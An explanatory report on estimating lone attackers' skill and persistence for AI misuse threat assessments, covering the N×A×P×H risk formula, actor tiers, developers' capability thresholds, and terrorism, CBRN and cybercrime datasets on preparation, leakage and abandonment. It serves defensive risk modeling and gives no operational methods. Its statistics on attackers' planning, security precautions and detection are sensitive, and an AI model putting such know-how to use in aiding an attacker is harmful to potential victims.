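# Modeling the skill and persistence of lone attackers in AI threat assessments

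## What a model of lone attackers contains and who uses it

A threat assessment of an AI model estimates how much more likely serious harm becomes once people can use the model. Developers do these assessments before they release a model, and some laws now require them to document how they do it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes the company's risk process for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the code of practice under the EU AI Act. Researchers at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute work on the same problem.

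A threat assessment covers what the AI system can do, how well its safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans and identity checks) hold up, and who might misuse it. An AI model that is harmless when its user loses interest after a day can be dangerous when someone works with it for a year, so an assessor needs to know roughly how many people of each kind there are. An attacker model quantifies this with a count of the people who start an attempt, a distribution of their skill, a distribution of the time they will spend, and a rule that links skill and time to the chance of success.

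### Terms and working definitions

A *lone actor* prepares and carries out an attack without direction or direct help from a group. A *novice* has little or no training relevant to the harm in question, whatever their general education, so a surgeon is a novice at breaking into computer networks. *Skill* is the chance that a person completes a given step of a harmful project correctly with the tools available. It depends on both the person and the step, and better tools raise it. *Persistence* is the time and effort a person puts in before succeeding, giving up or getting caught.

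A *starter* is someone who forms the intention to attack and takes a first practical step. Most starters go no further. An *attempt* is a project that someone pursues past a stated minimum of effort, and the minimum differs between sources. *Uplift* is how much using an AI model raises a person's chance of success, or how much time it saves them, compared with using other available tools.

Researchers define lone attackers differently. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (2016), written for a European project, covers 120 cases from 2000 to 2014 in thirty countries. Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues counted plots and attacks by individuals, pairs and groups of three, as long as nobody outside the cell directed the decision to act or directly supported the attack. The motive could not be purely personal or material gain, and the intended audience had to reach beyond the immediate victims. They required positive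 evidence for every criterion and excluded cases where the number of perpetrators was in doubt. They did not select cases by the attackers' skill, money or time.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) classify people by almost exactly the characteristics the European project ignored. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level. Theirs concerns novices, whom they equate with "lone wolves" and define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. They count an attempt when such a person has spent more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and they set no requirement about motive.

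The two populations only partly overlap. Two friends who share an ideology and plan an attack together belong in the European database but fall outside the Clymer definition. An extortionist who works alone with no political aim could fit the Clymer definition but fall outside the database. A plot that police break up on its tenth day counts as a case for Ellis and colleagues but not yet as an attempt for Clymer and colleagues. A former soldier acting alone is a lone actor on the European definition but not a novice in the skills the army taught him. An assessor who multiplies a count of attackers from one source by a chance of success from the other is therefore combining figures for two different groups. The records also have a selection bias, since plots that people abandon early rarely become public.

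### The risk formula

The standard formula for misuse has four factors, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025):

Expected harm per year = N × A × P × H

Here N is the number of actors, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. Murray and colleagues keep N and A separate because AI can affect them differently. A capable tool may lead more people to try, and it may also let each of them work faster. To find what an AI model adds, the assessor calculates the product twice, with and without the model, and subtracts.

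Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, merge N and A into a single yearly volume of attacks. For one class of low-skill account theft, they enter 80 million attacks, a 10 percent success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which gives $80 billion a year. Because they chose such figures to make all the classes add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion for global cybercrime, the calculation is a reasonable illustration of the formula but poor evidence about any single term in it.

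Skill mainly affects P. A harmful project has several steps, all of which must go right, and P is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Small differences in skill therefore compound. Someone with a 90 percent chance of success at each of ten steps finishes about 35 percent of the time, and with an 80 percent chance at each step, that falls to about 11 percent.

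Because the chances at each step compound, a model that uses average skill can understate the success rate. Suppose half of the people attempting a ten-step project have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each step, and the other half have a 50 percent chance. Using the average of 70 percent for every step gives a success rate of about 3 percent. The real rate across the two halves is about 17 percent, nearly all of it from the skilled half. Anterola and colleagues face a version of this problem. In their biological model, they set the chance at each step separately for each class of attacker, which accounts for the tendency of someone good at one step to be good at the next. Their cyber model leaves out this correlation, and they list the omission among their simplifying assumptions.

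Skill may also affect H. Ellis and colleagues found that people with military training or experience made up 19 percent of perpetrators and caused 29 percent of deaths. But firearms caused 89 percent of the deaths in that database, so this difference is weak evidence about how skill matters in projects that require technical work.

Persistence is harder to place because it affects three of the terms. It raises P, since more time means more chances to learn and to correct mistakes. Clymer and colleagues express this with a time-cost curve, which gives the chance of success as a function of time invested. To calculate risk, they combine the curve with a persistence distribution (they call it a "willingness to pay" distribution), which gives the share of starters who invest at least a given amount of time. Persistence can also lower A, because a person who spends a year on one project makes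 at most one attempt in that year. In high-volume cybercrime it raises A instead, because each attempt is short and a persistent offender makes more of them. The minimum effort that defines an attempt also determines how many people count towards N.

An invented example shows how much depends on that last choice. Take an abstract harmful project with 1,000 starters a year.

| Group | People | Chance of success each | Expected successes per year |
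|---|---|---|---|
| Quit within two weeks | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue for about two months | 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Work for a year | 10 | 2% | 0.20 |
| All starters | 1,000 | 0.029% on average | 0.29 |

The ten people in the tail of the distribution, who are unusually skilled or persistent, account for more than two-thirds of the expected successes. An AI model that tripled everyone's chance of success would add 0.40 expected successes a year among these ten, 0.18 in the middle group and none among the 900 who quit early.

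If only efforts involving more than two weeks of work count as attempts, this project has 100 attempts a year, with an average success rate of 0.29 percent. If taking the first practical step counts as an attempt, it has 1,000 a year, with an average success rate of 0.029 percent. Both pairs of figures correctly give 0.29 expected successes a year. Multiplying 1,000 attempts by 0.29 percent gives a result ten times too high. This mistake is easy to make when the count comes from a police database and the success rate comes from a panel of experts who had determined people in mind.

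Murray and colleagues estimate the terms from historical rates, case studies and structured expert judgement, in which each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. As a small check on the process, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with plenty of incident data. Anterola and colleagues point out that biology has no such data. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed P for a complete project, and H is hypothetical. Experts can refine their estimates there, but they have no past outcomes to check them against.

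### Actor tiers

Assessors cannot estimate each person's skill, so they sort attackers into *actor tiers*, classes defined by skill and resources. The common scale in cybersecurity comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and has five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Tiers help assessors discard implausible scenarios early. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of actor, target and type of attack, and drop those that make little sense, such as an OC1 amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target.

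Anterola and colleagues adapted the RAND scale into five attacker tiers for cyber misuse and used a separate set of four for biology.

| Scale | Whom it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, OC1–OC5 | Attackers trying to steal an AI developer's model weights | Hobbyist hackers | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Cyber, AT1–AT5 | People using AI tools against third parties | Low-skill, high-volume attackers | Operators at the level of a nation state |
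| Biological, BA1–BA4 | People pursuing a biological attack | Novices with a basic science education | State programmes |

A number on one scale does not correspond to the same number on another. RAND's OC classes describe people who break into AI companies and copy the weights, the files that contain a trained model, whereas the AT tiers describe people who use a model against someone else, with different resources and routes of attack. Anterola and colleagues warn that the two scales are not equivalent, although they use the probabilities for each step of an earlier OC3 scenario as placeholders for AT3.

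The tiers fit lone attackers only roughly. The biological scale runs from novices (BA1) through semi-skilled people with a master's-level education (BA2) and expert teams with doctorates and laboratory access (BA3) to states (BA4). A specialist acting alone, arguably the most worrying lone attacker, has no obvious place on it. The labels also leave out how long someone keeps trying. Two novices with the same degree are both BA1, even if one gives up after a weekend and the other works for two years.

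The cyber scale does include a kind of persistence, since AT1 means many attacks as well as little skill. In the illustrative calculation by Anterola and colleagues, the two lowest tiers cause about $50 billion of the $68 billion in yearly harm that AI adds. They acknowledge that these tiers dominate because of how they divided up the baseline. Even so, the result shows why one attacker model cannot serve both fields. A large N can make unskilled, impatient people costly in cybercrime, whereas the risk of a rare mass-casualty attack depends almost entirely on the tail of unusually skilled and persistent people.

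### What the companies' thresholds specify

Leading developers publish capability thresholds, which describe what an AI model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, noted in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that the published biological thresholds are mostly slight variations on one test: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' wording in July 2026, but by then Anthropic and Google had replaced the versions quoted in the comparison.

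Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns significant help to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". It gives undergraduate science and engineering degrees as an example of such a background but includes no figures. The upper threshold, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, is much more specific. It describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, which could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

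OpenAI's current wording appears in two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI describes as still the foundation of its approach, and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. In the newer document, Tier 2 for chemical and biological threats requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Clymer and colleagues use the term for someone with little or no relevant experience, so a test that recruits one kind of novice will not measure uplift for the other. For cyber offence, Tier 2 refers to uplift for "small organizations", so it is unclear whether help to a single person would count.

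Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers Google DeepMind's models and describes attackers by their resources. Its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats applies when a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale. In April 2026 Google added a lower, "tracked" level for the same actors, at which attacks could do significant but not severe harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers assessments against both levels. Google also says such actors are unlikely to pose as great a threat to its model weights as RAND's OC3 groups. This puts a rough upper limit on their ability to steal a model, but not on their laboratory ability.

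| Threshold | Skill | Resources | Time or effort | Baseline for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Basic technical background | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Recent PhDs from top programmes | Millions of dollars | Not given | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 2 | Basic relevant background | Not given | Not given | Tools available in 2021 |
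| OpenAI, cyber Tier 2 | Not given | "Small organizations" | Not given | Not given |
| Google, CBRN level 1 | Not given | Low to medium | Not given | No generative AI |
| Google, cyber level 1 | Not given | Not given | Not given | No generative AI |

The column for time has no figures. Two evaluators could apply the same sentence to the same AI model, one giving volunteers an afternoon and the other three months, and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading it. The wording also doesn't specify how many people must benefit. "Significantly help individuals" could mean a small gain for most people with a science degree or a large gain for one in a thousand of them, and the formula gives very different results in those cases.

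How much an AI model appears to help an attacker also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the tools of 2021, the measured help includes everything that chatbots have added since. The same model may add little to what a person could use today, including rival models.

Companies have made these decisions without an attacker model precise enough to settle them. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. When Google judges the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider how often people have tried to misuse models at that capability level, and it accepts that a high rate of attempts calls for stronger protection.

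## Estimating skill and persistence from terrorism records

To quantify skill and persistence, an assessor can start with people who have already attacked. Terrorism researchers use court documents, biographies and press reports to record the same details about each attacker, such as when he began to plan, whether he told anyone, and whether he trained with a weapon. Most of the cases are shootings, stabbings and bombings. They are decent evidence of how determined and careful lone attackers are, but much weaker evidence of how they would cope with a long technical project.

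### The main datasets

*Bombing Alone* (2014), by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, examined 119 lone-actor terrorists, and several later studies drew on its cases. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (2018), by Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, ranked the 119 cases by how much information existed about the preparations, kept 43, added 12 others, and coded all 55 on 198 variables. *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* (2017), by Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, compared two kinds of attacker using 33 of those 55 cases. Because the samples overlap, similar findings in the three studies are partly based on the same people.

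Two other studies used non-public files. In *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, Gill, Corner and colleagues used data that British police analysts had coded from police files, intelligence reports and interviews with case officers. The FBI combined its own case files with police reports, academic research and press coverage, according to Security Management's *FBI's Lone Offender Terrorism Report*.

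The remaining datasets are larger but contain less detail on each person. CNA's *Domestic Terrorism Offender Level Database Life Histories* (2025) covers American domestic extremists, a category that excludes people inspired by foreign groups such as Islamic State. Cengiz and Karademir's *Lone-Actor Terrorism: Patterns, Lethality, and Policy Imperatives* counts attacks worldwide from press reports. Binder's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (2025) summarises the CBRN cases tracked by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland.

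| Dataset | Sample | Place and period | Acted alone? | Plots that never became attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 people | Europe and North America, 1978–2015 | Yes | About a quarter |
| Gill and colleagues (British files) | 49 people | UK, 1995–2015 | Alone or in pairs, some under direction | Included |
| Ellis and colleagues | 120 cases | 30 European countries, 2000–2014 | Up to three people | Included |
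| FBI | 52 people | US, 1972–2015 | Yes | None |
| CNA | 319 people | US, 2001–2020 | Not required | None |
| Cengiz and Karademir | 923 attacks | 64 countries, 2010–2024 | Yes | None |
| Binder | 593 CBRN events | 65 countries, 1990–2024 | 14% individuals | 309 of the 593 |

Whether a dataset of lone attackers includes pairs matters. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* describes today's American perpetrators as almost always men acting alone or with one or two others. Schuurman and colleagues excluded pairs because two conspirators influence each other as members of a group do, while the British team kept them partly to enlarge a small sample.

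The largest dataset is the least typical of the threat AI developers usually have in mind. About half of its 923 attacks took place in Israel and Palestine. Europe and North America account for 39 percent, roughly 360 attacks in fifteen years, or about 24 a year. Many personal details are also missing. Cengiz and Karademir had prison histories for only 106 cases, and 70 of those attackers had been in prison. Reporters are more likely to mention a prison record than the lack of one, so an assessor can't infer that two-thirds of lone attackers are former prisoners.

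Schuurman and colleagues handle missing information better by reporting how often it was missing. They found that 35 percent of their sample took firearms training, and they had no data for another 29 percent. The true share therefore lies between 35 percent, if none of the unknown cases trained, and 64 percent, if all of them did. The ranges below for this study use the same method. They don't account for coding mistakes, and the lead author coded every case without a formal check of whether a second person would have coded them the same way.

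### Education, training and choice of weapon

Lone attackers are not especially uneducated. The security news site HSToday reports that three-quarters of the FBI's 52 offenders had completed at least some college, and only 8 percent had not finished high school. Most American adults have also completed some college. *The Base Rate Study*, which compared lone-actor terrorists with a survey of 2,108 members of the public, found university experience more common among the public. Neither result shows what the attackers studied, which an assessor of biological or cyber risk needs to know.

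The best-known work on fields of study concerns members of groups. For a 2009 article and the later book *Engineers of Jihad*, Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected biographies of several hundred violent Islamists. Engineers made up about 44 percent of those with higher education whose subject they could identify, far above engineering's share of students. To explain this, Gambetta and Hertog emphasize frustrated careers and a preference for order and certainty that they think is more common among engineers. They put less weight on groups recruiting people who can build things.

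If they are right, technical education and violent intent are correlated in at least one population. An assessor who multiplies the number of extremists by the share of engineers in the general public would then underestimate the number of skilled attackers. It is unclear how far this applies to lone actors, who may differ from people who join a movement in these traits, so it would be wrong to apply the 44 percent to them directly.

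The safer course is to run the attacker model both with and without such a correlation and see how much the answer moves.

Military training is easier to count, although the counts vary. Schuurman and colleagues found it in 15 to 22 percent of their cases, compared with 19 percent of the European perpetrators and 37 percent of the FBI's offenders. The FBI sample goes back to 1972 and includes men as old as 88, so many of them grew up when more Americans served. The FBI also found that length of service and performance varied widely among those who had served. Military service mostly teaches skills for the kinds of attacks that are already common in these datasets.

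The British files contain the most useful evidence about how attackers learn. Gill and colleagues found that 82 percent of the 49 people had learned from online sources, while just over 16 percent had received any hands-on training. Investigators found bomb-making manuals at the homes of 71 percent. Possessing such material is an offence under British law, so people who own it are more likely to end up in police files, and the true share among lone attackers is probably lower. Since most of this group had written instructions but few had hands-on training, an AI model that only repeats a manual would add little for people like these, but one that corrected their mistakes as they worked might add more.

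Weapon choice mostly reflects what people can get, rather than their skill. Guns feature in 62 percent of the cases in the 55-person study and 67 percent of the FBI's. Security Management reports that 69 percent of the offenders who used guns in the FBI's cases had bought them legally. Cengiz and Karademir found that knives and other hand-held weapons were the most common worldwide. Few attackers spent much. Only 13 percent of Schuurman's sample are known to have raised extra money, although the figure could be as high as 42 percent. That fits the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues put on a novice's budget.

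Some of the skill in these records came from other people. Between 29 and 36 percent of the 55 had help with preparation, and between 16 and 27 percent had help with planning. An assessor who applies their success rate to someone working without help will overestimate that person's chance of success.

### Why the records cannot show how often complex plans fail

Of the 55 people in the study by Schuurman and colleagues, 74 percent carried out an attack, and 13 percent failed during execution. The study does not separate these failures by how complicated the plan was. Cengiz and Karademir found that many knife and pistol attacks hurt nobody or caused only minor injuries, while rifles, explosives and vehicles were more likely to kill. Across all weapons, 28 percent of attacks killed someone.

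This is not evidence that complex plans work better, because a dataset of attacks leaves out many of the complex plans that fail. A man who tries for months to build a device and gives up has not carried out an attack, so the dataset omits him. It does include a man who attacks people with a kitchen knife but injures nobody.

Attackers also choose plans to suit their abilities. Schuurman and colleagues note that many of their subjects began gathering weapons before they had settled on a target, and suggest that lone actors may fit their intentions to their capabilities. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, reached a similar conclusion about lone actors and small cells that sought CBRN weapons. A high success rate among people who chose easy plans therefore does not show how well they would do at hard ones. If people decide what to attempt partly by what they think they can do,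 a capable AI assistant could increase the number of ambitious attempts as well as their chance of success.

### How long attackers prepare

Between 71 and 82 percent of the 55 lone attackers had at least a rudimentary plan, and 11 percent acted on the spur of the moment. Rehearsal was less common, with 38 percent known to have visited the target beforehand and 33 percent known to have practised shooting on their own. Either figure could be as high as two-thirds because information is missing for many attackers.

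Lindekilde and colleagues provide the best figures on duration. They divide attackers into two groups. The Autonomous are well integrated into an extremist movement but pursue a violent project alone. The Volatiles are impulsive, often have criminal records, and never fully gain the movement's trust.

| Average months before the attack or arrest | Autonomous (23 people) | Volatile (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
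| Forms the intention to attack | 30 | 16 |
| Starts planning | 10 | 4 |
| Starts preparing | 48 | 4 |
| Starts taking security precautions | 18 | 0.1 |
| First reveals a specific violent intent | 53 | 7 |

In the Autonomous column, the average attacker appears to have started preparing a year and a half before forming the intention to attack, and to have revealed a specific intent almost two years before forming it. This odd order probably has several causes. Researchers had dates for different people on different rows, so the averages do not describe one typical attacker. Some of the preparation was probably ordinary gun ownership, since fewer than half of the firearms in the 55-person study were acquired for the attack. When a source gave a range of dates, the coders used the earliest likely one, which lengthens the durations.

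Planning time is probably the most reliable of these measures, averaging four months for one group and ten for the other. Both averages come from small samples, so one very patient person can shift them. They also measure calendar time, whereas the time-cost curve that Clymer and colleagues use requires hours of work. Someone who buys a rifle, does nothing for a year and then picks a target in a weekend has a preparation time of twelve months but has done perhaps thirty hours of work.

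The same study is weak evidence that patience makes attackers deadlier, because the difference in average deaths between its groups depends on one attack. The Autonomous attackers killed an average of 10.3 people and the Volatiles an average of 2, but the Autonomous group includes Timothy McVeigh, whose bombing in Oklahoma City killed 168. At most 18 people in the group carried out an attack, so together they killed no more than about 185. Without McVeigh, the group's average drops to about one death, below the Volatiles' average. Lindekilde and colleagues acknowledge that a few very deadly attackers heavily influence the result.

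### Second attempts and abandoned plans

Few lone attackers are able to attack again. In the worldwide data from Cengiz and Karademir, 35 percent were killed by others during or after the attack, 32 percent were captured, 11 percent were wounded, 2 percent killed themselves and 21 percent escaped. Escapes were most common in Israel and Palestine, so for Europe and North America an assessor can reasonably set the number of completed attacks per attacker close to one. These figures don't cover false starts before the attack, such as a device that did not work or a target the attacker decided against. Changes of plan seem common among less patient attackers, as only 40 percent of the Volatiles attacked, or meant to attack, their original target, compared with 74 percent of the Autonomous group.

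The largest gap in these records is data on people who abandon their plots. A quarter of Schuurman's sample never attacked because police arrested them at an advanced stage, not because they gave up. Binder counts plots that stopped short of an attack, but groups abandoned plots with those the authorities broke up. He argues that abandoned and failed CBRN plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do, and recommends more detailed case studies. For now, these datasets don't show what share of people who start a plot quit after a week or a month, so an assessor has to correct for the missing people by other means.

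### Leakage

Threat assessors use the term *leakage* for anything an attacker does, on purpose or by accident, that reveals his motive or capability to others. Leakage is common, but its measured rate depends on what researchers count.

| What other people learned or saw | Share of cases | Study |
|---|---|---|
| His extremist convictions | 86–93% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| Suspicious, possibly violent activity | 58–65% | Schuurman and colleagues |
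| His specific intent | 64% | *Bombing Alone* |
| His planning or preparation | 63% | Gill and colleagues |
| A specific plan, such as whom he would kill | 26–33% | Schuurman and colleagues |
| His research, planning or preparation | 25% | FBI |

*Bombing Alone* puts specific intent at 64 percent, while the study by Schuurman and colleagues puts it at 26 percent. The two studies share 43 cases, so most of the gap must come from differences in definition. The British figure is higher than the FBI's partly because it includes bystanders who saw something worrying, such as a colleague looking at a bomb-making manual at work, without knowing what he planned. According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019), the FBI also found that 96 percent of the offenders it studied had produced writing or videos for others to see, although such material does not necessarily mention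 an attack.

Leakage is one of several signs of poor security. Only 26 to 44 percent of the 55 attackers took any steps to keep the plot secret, 24 percent tried to hide weapons or materials, and 6 percent protected their data. Almost half came into contact with the authorities while they were preparing, usually over a matter unrelated to the plot, and 27 percent were already suspected by police or intelligence agencies of involvement in terrorism.

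Evidence of leakage may exaggerate how careless lone attackers are. After an attack, investigators interview people who knew the attacker, and remarks that had seemed like bluster now look like warnings. People who keep quiet and then lose interest leave no record. Some attackers also leak because they want fame or approval, not because they are incompetent. Many more people make threats than carry them out, so leakage is a poor way to identify an attacker in advance, even if most attackers leak.

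Leakage matters to the attacker model mainly because it makes longer projects riskier, since each extra month of work is another month in which someone may notice. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a 3 percent chance of discovery each month. About 69 percent of projects would go undiscovered for a year, and about 40 percent for thirty months. A tool that shortens a project from thirty months to twelve would then make a completed attack more likely even if it did not improve the person's work.

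### The tail

Schuurman and colleagues argue that the popular image of the lone wolf comes from exceptions such as Ted Kaczynski and Anders Breivik. They warn that attackers who put effort into security and avoid leakage are among the most dangerous and may be the hardest to find.

Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, carried out bomb attacks in the United States from 1978 to 1995 and killed three people. He first killed someone in 1985, seven years after he began. His education had no direct bearing on bomb-making, so his case is mainly an example of persistence. Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, spent years preparing and had no professional training. Both men fit the usual definition of a novice when they started, but they were far more patient than an assessor would assume a typical novice to be.

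The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, alone sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish the origin of the anthrax. If the FBI was right, Ivins had decades of professional experience and legitimate access to a laboratory, so he did not need to spend years teaching himself. An AI model that supplies missing expertise could greatly help someone with Breivik's patience but hardly help someone with Ivins's career.

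Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate. If these were the only such attackers in forty years, and such people appeared independently at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number over that period would run from about 0.6 to 8.8, a fourteenfold range. These three are also only the well-known cases, and the count omits equally patient people who failed without attracting notice.

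The deadliest attackers are not necessarily the most skilled. The 923 attacks in the worldwide dataset killed about 940 people. Breivik's attack and Omar Mateen's in Orlando in 2016, which killed 49, would together make up 13 percent of those deaths. Mateen used guns against a crowd, which took little technical ability. An assessor who infers skill from the number of deaths will put attackers like him in the wrong tier.

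### Lone actors who sought chemical or biological weapons

The CBRN data come closest to the scenarios in the companies' thresholds. Binder attributes 14.2 percent of the 593 events to individuals, which is about 84 events, or two to three a year worldwide. The recent rate is probably lower, since no year after 2017 has had more than ten events of any kind. The events include plots as well as attacks, and more than three-quarters involved chemical agents.

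START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, which uses an earlier version of the START data, reports that 14 percent of perpetrators in 458 events from 1990 to 2011 were lone actors or members of small independent cells. In Binder's figures, individuals and small cells together account for 22 percent. Binder's 14 percent covers a different group, so the matching percentages do not confirm each other.

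The same START analysis found that 51 percent of the events involving lone actors and small cells reached an attack, compared with 42 percent of those involving formal organisations. This is surprising because Schuurman and colleagues cite American research on terrorism in general in which lone actors completed fewer of their attacks than groups did. One explanation is that lone actors chose cruder CBRN weapons, as START researcher Lauren Pinson noted. Another is that the records may miss more of the lone actors' failures, since a lone person's abandoned idea leaves almost no evidence, while investigators can find the members, documents and purchases from an organisation's abandoned programme. If many lone failures are missing, 51 percent is too high. Even the events that reached an attack did not always cause serious harm. Of the 284 attacks by all kinds of actor, only 65 are known to have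 killed anyone with the agent.

Binder concludes that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience, and that most of those with an ideological motive are no more capable than ordinary criminals. Sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon and, in his data, limited to criminal cases involving insiders. Only 28 of the 284 attacks used a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have involved a toxin.

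This record supports a low starting estimate for the chance that an unaided novice succeeds, but it is weaker evidence that the chance will stay low. All but the last few years of data predate capable AI models, and the people in the record may have chosen crude methods because they knew they could not manage anything else.

### Which quantities the records support

| Quantity | Range from the records | How far to trust it |
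|---|---|---|
| Lone attacks per year, Europe and North America | About 24 | Reasonable for recorded attacks; leaves out plots |
| CBRN plots and attacks by individuals per year, worldwide | 2–3, probably fewer since 2017 | Rough; leaves out purely criminal cases and undetected plots |
| Attackers with military training | 15–37% | Reasonable, but says little about technical skill |
| Attackers with hands-on training for the attack | About 16% | One British sample |
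| Attackers who had help with preparation | 29–36% | Reasonable for well-documented cases |
| Average time from first planning to attack or arrest | 4–10 months | Rough; calendar time, 33 people |
| Average time from intention to attack or arrest | 16–30 months | Weak; uncertain dates |
| Cases in which someone knew of the plan or preparations | 25–64% | Depends on the definition |
| Attackers who took security precautions | 26–44% | Reasonable for well-documented cases |
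| Number of starters | None | Not supported |
| Share of starters who give up, and when | None | Not supported |
| Hours of work invested | None | Not supported |
| Chance that a novice completes a long technical project | None | Not supported; the record suggests only that it has been low |
| Rate of highly skilled or very persistent attackers | None | A few famous cases |
| Correlation between skill and persistence | None | Not supported |

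## Estimating skill and persistence from cybercrime records

Cybercrime offers better evidence than terrorism on how much work attackers put in and when they give up, because attempts are numerous, the same people repeat them, and computers log many automatically. The largest terrorism dataset in the previous section covers 923 attacks. In *Heterogeneity in trajectories of cybercriminals* (2021), van de Weijer, Holt and Leukfeldt analysed 2.7 million website defacements from a period of about seven years, attributed to 66,553 hackers. In a defacement, an intruder replaces a site's page with their own message.

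Few sources track one attacker from first attempt to last. A server log records attempts but not who made them. A forum archive can cover one username for years, but it contains only what the owner chose to post, and attackers mostly disclose their successes. Court files link people to their acts, but cover only those the police caught. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks for the non-profit SaferAI and found little public data on how many attackers there are or how often they try.

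### Underground forums and defacement archives

People trade stolen data, hacking tools and advice on underground forums. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects posts from these forums in a database called CrimeBB. When Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues introduced it in 2018, it held 48 million posts from about a million accounts on four forums. By 2022 it held nearly 100 million, according to *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023).

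Most of these accounts don't belong to serious criminals. For *Characterizing Eve* (2018), Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues studied one of the largest forums and looked for activity that predicts whether a member will come to interest the police. They concluded that the vast majority of members commit minor offences at most. An assessor who treats each account as a starter will count many onlookers as attackers, and will count anyone with several accounts more than once.

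A few attackers carry out a large share of attacks. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022) covers low-level attackers in the months around Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Over six months, ten people carried out 30 percent of recorded website defacements, and the most active of them carried out 8 percent, or about 22,700. That is roughly 125 a day, far too many to do by hand, so the count reflects his software as well as his effort, and someone with half as many defacements may have worked just as many hours.

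Attacks connected with the war were even more concentrated. After the invasion, the top ten defacers made 40 percent of the attacks on Ukrainian sites and 54 percent of those on Russian sites. One person made 23 percent of the attacks on Russian sites. Most participants soon lost interest, and attacks on both countries fell away within weeks.

People also leave cybercrime because they burn out, which reveals more about their persistence than an arrest does. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that members of cybercrime communities are far more likely to burn out than to leave through the justice system. If someone burns out after six months, that is roughly how long he was willing to continue, whereas an arrest at six months gives only a minimum. Cybercrime records can therefore fill a gap in the terrorism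 records, where almost every duration ends with an attack or an arrest.

The date of someone's last post is a poor measure of when he quit, though. He may have changed his username, moved to private chat, or never discussed his crimes in public. *Entanglement* (2022) examined three users of an internet marketing forum whose businesses had ties to cybercrime by 2017 and 2018. One posted 457 public comments and another 169, and none of the comments studied hinted at crime. The researchers knew about the ties from private conversations. Counting crime-related posts would have shown no effort by any of the three.

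### Decoy systems

Researchers can watch intruders directly by setting up decoy computers, known as honeypots, for them to break into. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised experiment in which some honeypots displayed a legal warning once the intruder was inside. The first trial used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

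The warning shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. Persistence therefore depends partly on how much risk a person thinks he is taking, so an assessor should not treat it as a fixed trait.

Decoys can also reveal skill. Andréanne Bergeron and Olivier Bilodeau of the security company GoSecure recorded more than 100 hours of intruders' screens over three years and presented the results in 2023. They sorted the intruders into five types by behaviour. One type had no apparent hacking skill, and Bergeron and Bilodeau suspected that they had got their access from someone else.

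A short visit does not necessarily mean that an intruder lacks persistence. One who leaves after ten minutes may have decided that the machine was worthless and moved on to another. Murray and colleagues cite the security company Secureworks, which found that the average time ransomware attackers spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks thought attackers were hurrying to avoid detection, but also that they might be less skilled than their predecessors. Someone who estimated persistence from the length of these visits would have concluded instead that attackers had become much less determined.

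### Police and court records

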